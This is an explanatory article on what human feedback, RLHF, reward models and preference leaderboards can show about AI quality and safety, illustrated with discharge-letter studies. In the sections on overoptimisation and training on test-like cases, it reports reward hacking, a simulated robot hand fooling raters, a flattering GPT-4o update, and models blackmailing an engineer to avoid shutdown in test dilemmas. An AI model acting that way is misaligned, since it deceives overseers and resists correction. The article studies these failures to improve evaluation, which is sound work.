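# What human feedback can establish about AI system performance and safety

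## Kinds of human feedback and kinds of claim

Human feedback is any recorded human judgment of an AI system's output or conduct. Examples include a patient clicking the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, a physician marking the same answer against a checklist, and a security tester writing up how the chatbot came to reveal someone else's records. Companies that build large language models, the text-producing programs behind today's chatbots, collect such judgments in bulk. They use the judgments to train and rank models, and cite them when arguing that a model is ready for release.

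Drawing conclusions about an AI system from human feedback puts a lot of weight on judgments that people often make in a few seconds. The finding that seven users in ten preferred a new version describes what some people chose. Whether it also shows that the new version works, or that it is safe, depends on who judged, what they saw and which question they answered.

### Forms of feedback

A person who judges outputs is a rater, whether that person is a paid annotator, a domain expert or an ordinary user. These are the common forms a rater's judgment takes:

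| Form | Who judges | What that person sees | The question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | Annotator, expert or user | Two outputs for the same request | Which is better? |
| Rating scale | Annotator, expert or user | One output | How good is it, say from 1 to 5? |
| Thumbs up or down | A user who cares to click | The answer to their own request | Good or bad? |
| Expert rubric | A specialist | An output, often beside its source material | Does it meet each criterion on a written list? |
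| Red-team report | A tester trying to make the system fail | Whatever the attempts bring out | What went wrong, and how? |
| Questionnaire after use | A user | The whole experience, from memory | Was it clear, useful, trustworthy? |
| Complaint | A user or someone else affected | The consequences, sometimes days later | None; the person volunteers it |

Preference feedback records which of two or more outputs a person likes better. Paired comparisons, which produce this kind of feedback, are among the most common forms in AI training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives two reasons: people generally find comparisons easier to supply than ratings, and the second output serves as a visible baseline. Someone who scores a single output has to keep their own standard consistent from one item to the next. However, each comparison carries little information. A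 vote for A over B looks the same whether both answers are excellent or both are dangerous.

How far apart AI models appear can depend heavily on the form of the question. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*, a panel of eye specialists scored patient leaflets from three AI models for accuracy on a five-point scale. The averages were close, at 4.60 for ChatGPT, 4.55 for Google Gemini and 4.20 for Microsoft Copilot. When the same panel saw the three versions side by side and picked the one they would give to patients, they chose ChatGPT's 82% of the time. Both results can be right, because a small but consistent advantage produces a lopsided vote, and choosing a leaflet for patients involves more than judging its accuracy.

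Thumbs and complaints raise a different problem because users decide whether to judge at all. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates feedback that a system requests from feedback that people volunteer. The designer knows how outputs were selected for requested feedback, but people who volunteer feedback choose which outputs to judge, and they tend to click when an answer is very good or very bad. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and receives 300 clicks, 240 of them thumbs up. Then 80% of the clicks are favourable, but 97% of the answers have no verdict, and the missing verdicts don't establish approval. A quality-management glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly cautions that an absence of complaints does not necessarily mean high satisfaction.

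One study can collect several forms of feedback, and reporting only one of them can change the impression the study gives. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues, 2025) gave 129 patients in a Croatian emergency eye unit two explanations of their own visit, one by the treating doctor and one by OpenAI's GPT-5, in the same layout and without saying which was which. Patients rated each text from 1 to 5 on ten statements and then named an overall preference. The doctors' texts scored 4.30 for empathy and GPT-5's scored 3.97. But overall preferences were almost evenly split, with 47 patients choosing the doctor's text, 43 choosing GPT-5's and 39 having no preference.

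### Shaping a model and testing one

Developers use human feedback to shape models, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned predictor of human preference scores highly. They also use it to test models, holding a model fixed and using people's judgments to learn about it.

The same thousand comparisons could be used to train a model or to evaluate it. A noisy or unbalanced batch may still improve a model during training, but a tester who wants to draw a conclusion about the model needs to know which outputs people judged, who selected those outputs, and whether the developer had already trained the model to do well on that kind of judgment.

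### Four claims about one assistant

A hospital might offer patients who are going home an AI assistant that rewrites their discharge letter in plain language and answers questions about it, such as which tablets to stop, when to come back and what symptoms to worry about. Someone might make any of four claims for this assistant.

1. **People prefer it.** Given the choice, patients pick its letter over the ordinary one.
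2. **It performs the task.** Patients who read its letter come away knowing what they have to do.
3. **It rarely fails in stated use.** Over a stated number of letters, for the patients and conditions the hospital has named, errors stay below a stated rate.
4. **It is safe.** Using it does not expose patients or anyone else to unacceptable harm, counting how bad the rare errors are and what happens when people use it in ways nobody planned.

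Each claim generally takes more evidence than the one above it, but a claim can be true even when one above it is false. For example, an assistant that answered every question with "ask your nurse" might be quite safe, although nobody would prefer it. Each claim can also be true while the next one down the list is false, so evidence for one claim is not enough to establish the next.

Whether people prefer a text and whether they perform better with it are separate questions. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional letter, invented for the study, with a version rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-4. Among 341 adults recruited online, readers of the rewritten letter were more satisfied (a median of 4 out of 5, against 2) and more confident that they could follow the instructions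 without further explanation (also 4 against 2). They also did better on most of the comprehension questions, so satisfaction and understanding mostly rose together. However, they were not significantly better at finding the date of the follow-up appointment, and neither were readers of the GPT-4 letter in a second study with 791 medical and nursing students. For the task of getting patients back on the right day, the study therefore found higher confidence but no clear gain in performance. Preference and performance could also diverge completely, since a letter can become more pleasant to read by leaving out information the patient needs. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* reports that experts rated the simplified summaries as highly comprehensible to lay readers, and raises this trade-off for complex originals.

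An assistant can also do the job overall and still fail often. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, had 48 standardized patients, people trained to play patients for teaching purposes, read both a standard letter and a GPT-4 version of it. Physicians had listed 24 safety-related points for each of three cases. GPT-4 left 5 of the 72 points out of its letters, and the team removed those from the main analysis for both versions. With the GPT-4 letter, readers fully reported 45.7% of the remaining points, up from 38.5% with the standard letter, and missed 24.3%, down from 34.8%. Five omissions across three letters are too few to estimate how often GPT-4 omits such points, and they don't show that omissions are rare. Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing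 Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department*, cite a more serious problem with earlier models, potentially harmful inaccuracies in up to 18% of discharge materials, and report that newer models have reduced the risk.

To claim that failures are rare, the hospital has to say what counts as a failure, who or what decides (engineers call this the oracle), and what mix of patients and requests the assistant will meet (its operational profile). Suppose it does this and finds one faulty letter in 10,000. With 20,000 discharges a year, it can expect about two faulty letters annually. If one of them lists ten times the right dose of a blood thinner, the assistant may be unsafe despite its excellent failure rate. The assistant may also be unsafe when its answer is correct. For example, a patient with new chest pain might ask at two in the morning whether the pain can wait until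 Thursday's appointment, and the assistant, which the hospital approved only for explaining letters, might correctly restate that the appointment is on Thursday.

A model can also make no errors of one kind and still make errors of a worse kind. In *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education*, researchers rated 25 answers about heart attacks from each of three models as correct, incomplete, incorrect or potentially harmful. They rated none of ChatGPT's answers incorrect, compared with one of Claude's and four of Gemini's, but they rated two of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, compared with one from each of the other models. These numbers are far too small to rank the models. Rehman's team still want a clinician to review every discharge text before the patient gets it.

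### Validity, rater agreement and system reliability

A measure is valid if it captures what people use it to measure. A bathroom scale, for example, is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of health. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, describes several ways to check validity. If a hospital uses satisfaction scores to measure how well patients understand their letters, the scores should predict a separate outcome, such as who takes the right tablets a week later (criterion validity). They should also rise and fall with other measures of understanding, such as a quiz (convergent evidence), and should not change when something irrelevant does, such as the typeface (discriminant evidence).

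*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names two typical ways that measures go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the measure covers only the part of the job that AI makes easier. In construct-irrelevant variance, something irrelevant to the construct, such as fluent or wordy prose, affects the score. A measure that is valid for one claim and use may not be valid for another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a system that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Evidence that it detects the disease supports using it for detection, but using it to guide referral or treatment in a given clinic needs further validation.

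Rater agreement is how far different raters, or one rater at different times, give the same output the same judgment. The simplest figure is the percentage of matching verdicts, but two raters who approve almost everything will match often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the Turin study by Bert and colleagues, two doctors checked the GPT-4 letters for accuracy and agreed 81.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.00. These figures are consistent. If, for example, one doctor passes all of eleven items and the other passes nine, they agree on nine of eleven, or 81.8%. But when one doctor passes everything, the agreement expected by chance is also nine of eleven, so kappa is 0.

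High agreement among raters does not guarantee validity, because they may share a bias or all reward the same pleasant tone. Nor does it mean that the system is dependable. The two clinicians who scored readers' answers for Holderried and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, yet by their scoring readers missed 24.3% of the safety points. Agreement and dependability are easily confused because people call both "reliability". In psychology and statistics, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same answer. In engineering, system reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, without failure, over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. From here on, "rater agreement" means consistency among judges and "system reliability" means freedom from failure in use.

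### Testing, evaluation, verification, validation

Engineers and regulators have their own terms for checking a system, and they use some of them loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun drafting a common vocabulary for AI. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is an outline that NIST plans to develop and then submit to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Its definitions are provisional, since NIST still listed the draft as an outline on July 30, 2026, but they draw on established ISO texts. The definitions of verification and validation come from ISO 9000, a quality-management standard, and the definition of testing comes from the ISO 17000 family on conformity assessment. The last definition in the table below comes from that family's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020).

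| Term | Definition | For the discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Finding out whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria, by a documented method | The hospital compares three products against its list of needs |
| Verification | An evaluation of whether the product meets its specification | A checker confirms that every drug and dose in the record appears in the letter, as the specification demands |
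| Validation | An evaluation of whether the product meets the requirements of its intended use | The hospital finds out whether its own patients can act on the letters at home |
| Testing | One method of evaluation: measuring defined characteristics by a strict, repeatable procedure | Staff run 500 fixed records through the assistant and count letters with a missing dose |
| Conformity assessment | Demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled | The maker, or an outside body, shows that the assistant meets a published standard |

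Evaluation is the broad term. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one way to carry out an evaluation, as are methods such as interviewing users. NIST also complains that some uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with each other and with how other fields use the term.

Verification and validation are the pair people most often confuse. According to Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, verification gives confidence that "the system was built correctly" (*verification*, 2024), and validation gives confidence that "the correct system was built" (*validation*, 2024). An assistant can pass verification and fail validation. For example, if the specification for an appointment letter mistakenly leaves out the date, a letter without the date meets the specification but is no use to the patient.

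The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines verification and validation a little differently, as ways of checking claims. Verification confirms that a claim, typically about existing results, is true, and validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The same document classifies conformity assessment by who does it: the provider (first party), someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser (second party), or someone independent of both (third party). A consultant working under the provider's control still counts as first party. European Union law requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, as *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains.

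### Where a user's rating fits

A user's rating bears more directly on validation than on verification, which compares the system with a written specification. Most patients have never seen the assistant's specification, and a patient who rates a letter 5 out of 5 for clarity cannot know that it omitted a line from the medical record. A pharmacist or a fairly simple program could find the omission by comparing the letter with the record.

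Validation compares the system with the needs of its intended use. Only the user knows some things about those needs, such as whether a letter answered their question and whether they could follow it at home with a new set of pills. According to NIST, validation requires insight into the system's user or owner, while verification does not. An evaluator can break user satisfaction into narrow metrics for automated testing or ask people about it as a whole in a survey. Measuring narrower concepts can give more consistent results, but it covers less of what satisfaction involves.

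Even the more direct evidence is partial. A rating records how well the user thinks the system met the need, which may differ from how well it did. The Turin readers felt far more able to follow their instructions but were no better at finding the appointment. Patients can also be poor judges of needs they don't know they have, such as the need for a warning about a side effect that hasn't appeared yet.

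Ratings can sometimes verify that a system meets its specification. If the hospital's specification says "patients rate clarity at 4 or higher on average", a survey of patients checks that requirement directly. Unlike a score of 2 out of 5, a complaint that a letter lacked a dose gives the hospital a specific fault to look up in the record.

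## How feedback trains a model, and what that does to its value as evidence

Suppose the maker of the discharge assistant trains it on patients' comparisons of letters, then shows the new letters to other patients and reports that 80% prefer them. The maker trained the assistant to get that result. Training can raise approval by improving the letters or by adding features that people approve of for other reasons, and the 80% figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Its value to a hospital as evidence depends on how the training worked.

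### From comparisons to a trained model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps, which developers often repeat. Before the first step, the model has usually learned to produce text by training on web pages and other writing. Many developers also train it on example answers that people wrote.

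The first step is collecting feedback. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and raters say which is better.

In the second step, the developer fits a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an output. This is usually a language model with a modified final layer, so that it takes in a request and an answer and produces a single number, the reward r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two rewards into the probability that a rater picks one answer over the other:

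P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the reward model puts A ahead by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Reducing the total penalty over thousands of comparisons raises the rewards of the kinds of answers that raters pick and lowers the rest.

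The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to a large number of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People don't need to read these answers, which is why a limited stock of human judgments can steer a very large amount of training. The algorithm tries to maximise

average predicted reward − λ × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and λ sets the price of drifting. For a single answer, the drift is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. If the starting model would write a certain letter 1% of the time and the trained model writes it 20% of the time, the drift is log 20, or about 3. With λ at 0.1, the letter loses 0.3 from its reward, and the KL is the average of such drifts over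 the trained model's answers.

The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of outputs and is least reliable on text unlike them. Casper and colleagues report that, without such a penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

Developers can also skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. For any given reward r, the model that best balances reward against drift gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ). Solving for r gives r = λ × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a constant that depends only on the request. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, so the chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the probabilities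 that the trained and starting models assign to A and B. The developer can therefore adjust the language model directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the gaps between them, so it doesn't change any predicted choice. The predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring of two letters is 73% whether their rewards are 5 and 4 or −10 and −11. Comparisons therefore determine differences in reward but not the absolute level of quality. Since raters compare answers to the same request, the data would also allow a different constant to be added for each request. A reward model might give 6 to an answer about bandages and 2 to an answer about blood thinners even though no rater compared the two.

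An average reward of 4.2 therefore has no meaning until someone anchors the scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted every reward model so that the starting model's answers scored 0 on average. A hospital could anchor the scale to a letter that its pharmacists had checked line by line. A new letter's reward would then estimate how often people would pick it over the checked one, which is useful but still measures only preference.

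Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, option A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Option B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and appears to be worth 0 in the other 60%, because the evaluator overlooks its value. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B is worth at least 4 on average. The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the strength of a preference from how consistent the choices are, so it treats a 95% majority as a bigger difference in quality than a 73% majority. That estimate can be misleading when the raters were careless or wanted different things. It can also overstate how good an option is, which matters for safety when a letter that most people like slightly better is disastrous for a few of them.

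### The founding results and current practice

Two OpenAI studies made the method famous. One of them, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

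*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied RLHF to general instructions and introduced InstructGPT. Raters compared the largest InstructGPT model with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model it was fine-tuned from. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3.

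These win rates support the claim that people prefer the trained model, at least for the requests in the study. The team needed other measures to establish anything more. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. That is a large improvement, but InstructGPT still made things up in about one answer in five, and nobody could have inferred that from the 85% win rate.

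Laboratories have since added other sources of training signal to human comparisons. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's long statement of the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models, describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, though it warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match. All other guidance and training should be consistent with it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the report that accompanied the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, gives alignment with the constitution as the goal of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. It also says that crowd workers help to improve the models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", so people still compare outputs as one part of the process.

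AI models do much of the judging in that process. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers made a set of training conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted and revised the requests, answered them, then reviewed each conversation against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. A model trained without that final rewrite misbehaved in 19% of test cases, compared with about 1% for a model trained with it. Human judgment enters mostly through the constitution and the researchers' decisions about which data to keep, and the process doesn't require human raters to compare answers.

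The remaining ingredient is a reward that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on such rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in January 2025. It explained that learned reward models could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. It still used reward models for the companion model, DeepSeek-R1, to capture human preferences in areas where no simple rule exists. In a hospital letter, for example, a program can check the doses but cannot so easily check whether a frightened patient will understand them.

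This mixture makes a current model's win rate harder to interpret, because the win rate reflects all of the training and doesn't isolate the effect of the human comparisons. An outsider also needs to know which of the other training signals resemble the test.

### Why a training target loses value as a test

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too general, since people who train for a target often also get better at what it is meant to measure. The argument for the law has several premises, and any of them can be false.

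1. **The measure sometimes errs.** On some outputs the score is higher than the quality that anyone cares about, and on others it is lower.
2. **Training responds only to the score.** An output that scores 5 because it is good and an output that scores 5 by mistake get the same encouragement.
3. **Training can reach the errors.** Among the outputs that the model could learn to produce, some score well because the measure errs in their favour.
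4. **The test shares the errors.** Whoever evaluates the finished model uses the same measure, or another that goes wrong on the same outputs.

If all four hold, training picks out favourable errors along with real quality, and the test counts both as quality.

Suppose that the true quality of a model's letters has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's score equals true quality plus an independent error with the same average and standard deviation. On letters picked at random, the errors average out to 0, so the average score matches the average quality. If the model instead writes 100 letters for each patient and only the highest-scoring one is kept, the scores of the kept letters will average about 3.5. Their true quality will average about 1.8, because quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for about half of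 a kept letter's score. The kept letters are better than the average letter, but their scores overstate their quality by about 1.8 on average, and this can't be detected from the scores alone.

Checkable rewards help most with premise 3. If a program verifies every dose in the letter against the record, there will be few errors in how doses are scored for training to exploit. Training may still exploit errors in whatever the program doesn't check, such as a warning that no rule requires. Evaluators can do the most about premise 4, by choosing a different test.

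Errors can enter RLHF in at least two ways. The reward model may mispredict what raters would say, and the raters may approve of things that don't serve them. Casper and colleagues describe a case of the second kind, in which a simulated robotic hand was learning to grasp an object and people judged it from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it, and the raters could not tell that it wasn't.

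The same concern applies to a public leaderboard once developers train models to win its votes, and to any chatbot whose maker tunes it on users' approval. OpenAI had this problem in 2025, when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Training past the point where a higher score still means better outputs is called overoptimisation. Measuring it with real people takes a very large number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as the better one. The team set aside a tenth of the pairs for checking and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised language models against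 the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, has it write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the example of the 100 letters. With either method, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Someone watching only the proxy score would have seen steady improvement even after the outputs had started getting worse.

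The team fitted a formula to each gold curve, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the gains reverse as the model drifts. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and falls to zero at d = 4.

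The team chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers per request, then tested its predictions by running the experiment with up to 60,000, and found that it still fitted.

The falling part of the curve is worse than the example of the 100 letters, where true quality rose more slowly than the score but never fell. Gao and colleagues prove that independent, well-behaved noise can produce only that slower rise. They think the decline happens mainly because optimisation leads the model to produce answers for which what the reward model learned no longer holds. For instance, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

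Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. The KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early and did not measurably improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, though the team warned that this finding might depend heavily on their settings.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula above described them well for DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse.

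More feedback raises the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much true quality a given number of comparisons can buy in a simplified model, where the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the permitted drift, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as M grows. If p is 1 and drift is not the limiting factor, increasing M from 10,000 to a million raises the ceiling by only about 21%. Permitting more drift than the data can support does not raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation. In experiments with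 up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern fitted the results closely.

These experiments treat the gold reward model as right by definition, so they measure the harm from mispredicting the judge but not any harm from the judge being wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. The summarisation study from 2020 found the same basic effect with real raters, which is some evidence that it isn't an artefact. The raters liked the summaries better at first and then worse as optimisation went on, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences.

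The 2022 curves might also be too optimistic for today's systems. Gao and colleagues said that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model strategically, and that their formulas might break down for models that were.

### Training on cases like the test

The same argument applies to tests of behavior. Kutasov and colleagues studied fictional dilemmas that tempt an AI model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

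The team first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well, and the team suspects that the preference model scored conduct poorly in such unfamiliar settings. Training on transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its ethics lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of that data lowered it to about 1%.

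Training on cases like the test greatly reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

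Training on conversations about users' ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. These conversations were quite unlike the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. A low score on the test is stronger evidence here because the training did not directly teach the model to achieve it.

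The judges in these experiments were mostly AI models, so the results don't directly measure what happens to human ratings. They do show that a test can lose much of its value when developers train a model on similar cases, even if they never train it on the test itself. Human feedback may also fail to cover the situations in which a model is used. Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misbehaviour largely to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of RLHF data from ordinary chats. That data had been enough when people mainly chatted with models, but not once models could use tools and act on their own.

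It is still unclear how general the problem is. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgment from a research plan, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, though it comes from people who investigate such failures.

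Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to improve scores on several public safety benchmarks at once, for ten kinds of failure including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced failures on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and in multi-turn audits, and they worked on larger models. Optimising for a test evidently doesn't always produce a narrow fix, but Chen and colleagues could show this only because they had kept other tests out of the optimisation.

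### What fresh raters and new tasks restore

Instead of using a model's own reward model to evaluate it, a developer can have people who took no part in the training judge it on requests that weren't used in training. This completely removes part of the problem. If the reward model learned to give higher scores to answers with bullet points, and no human shares that preference, a panel of humans will not repeat the mistake.

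How much of the feedback's value as evidence a fresh panel restores depends on which errors it shares with the old one. In the 100-letter example, the winning letter's score overstated its quality by about 1.8. Suppose that half of the error variance belongs to the reward model and the original raters, and the other half is common to people in general, such as a tendency to trust confident prose. A large enough fresh panel averages out its own members' quirks but repeats the common error. It would rate the letter at about 2.7 when its true quality is 1.8, which removes half of the overstatement. Fresh raters would remove all of it if all the error belonged to the reward model, and none if all the error were common to people.

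The InstructGPT team divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had been trained on and 69.6% of the choices made by raters they had not. Raters who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT, by margins similar to those among raters who had. So the model had not merely learned to please a few particular contractors. However, the experiment can't show whether the raters agreed because they shared good judgment or because they shared a bias.

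How evaluators are chosen therefore matters more than whether they are new. If a laboratory recruits its safety evaluators from the same platforms as the workers who compare outputs for training, and gives them similar instructions, they are different people but may make the same mistakes. A pharmacist with the medical record open is less likely to make the patients' mistakes, because the pharmacist has different information and is answering a different question.

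New tasks show whether the improvement extends to letters the developer didn't train for, while fresh raters can tell a hospital whether other people like the same kinds of letters. The tasks have to differ from the training cases in the right way, since Kutasov and colleagues' training cases were also newly invented and differed from the test only in detail. Held-out tasks also become less useful as evidence once a developer has seen the results and adjusted the model to improve them, because the tasks are then, to some degree, part of the training.

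Fresh feedback can also improve training. Developers often collect new comparisons on the current model's outputs and fit a new reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 7.4 would end with no gain, while covering the same distance in four stages would gain about 5.1. The calculation assumes that both coefficients stay the same from stage to stage and that distances add up, and the team had not tested either assumption. Even if both hold, new reward models recover only the losses that β describes. They leave the α term unchanged, including the loss from ordinary noise, and they can't correct errors that the new raters share with the old ones.

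### Fixable and fundamental limits

Casper and colleagues call a problem with RLHF tractable if improved methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They admit that the boundary is not sharp. For example, careless mistakes by raters count as tractable because developers can reduce them, though never eliminate them.

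| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative raters; careless mistakes; raters who see too little of the situation | People cannot judge very difficult work well; models can mislead them |
| Reward model | Learning the wrong lesson from correct labels | One reward function cannot represent people who want different things; optimising an imperfect measure leads to reward hacking |
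| Trained model | Weakness against deliberate attack; loss of variety in outputs | Behaviour can go wrong in new conditions even if every reward in training was correct |

Most of the improvements a developer can buy with a larger budget, such as more careful raters and more varied requests, address the tractable problems. Recent practice fits this division between tractable and fundamental problems fairly well, since when a program can check a proof, a person does not have to judge it. The fundamental problems remain wherever human approval is still the only available standard.

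The last fundamental problem in the table would weaken the evidence even if the feedback were flawless. Perfect judgments of a model's conduct in training would cover only the situations that arose there, and the hospital's patients may present different ones.

Casper and colleagues also note that the reward model is hard to check. Developers usually have no known true reward to compare it with, so they train a model against it and ask people whether they like the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the evaluation signal, so failures in the two will be correlated. They propose using several safety measures that fail in different ways, but add that such measures may be hard to find because many of RLHF's weaknesses are common to other ways of training AI systems.

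## What it means when people prefer one model to another

Arena is the largest public leaderboard that ranks AI models by human preference. It began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, then became a company named LMArena, later renamed Arena. On November 22, 2026, its main text ranking listed 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). AI companies follow the ranking closely and pay Arena for private evaluations. The evaluation business reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

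### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one or calls a tie, and Arena then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, which makes it harder for people to vote for a company they already like.

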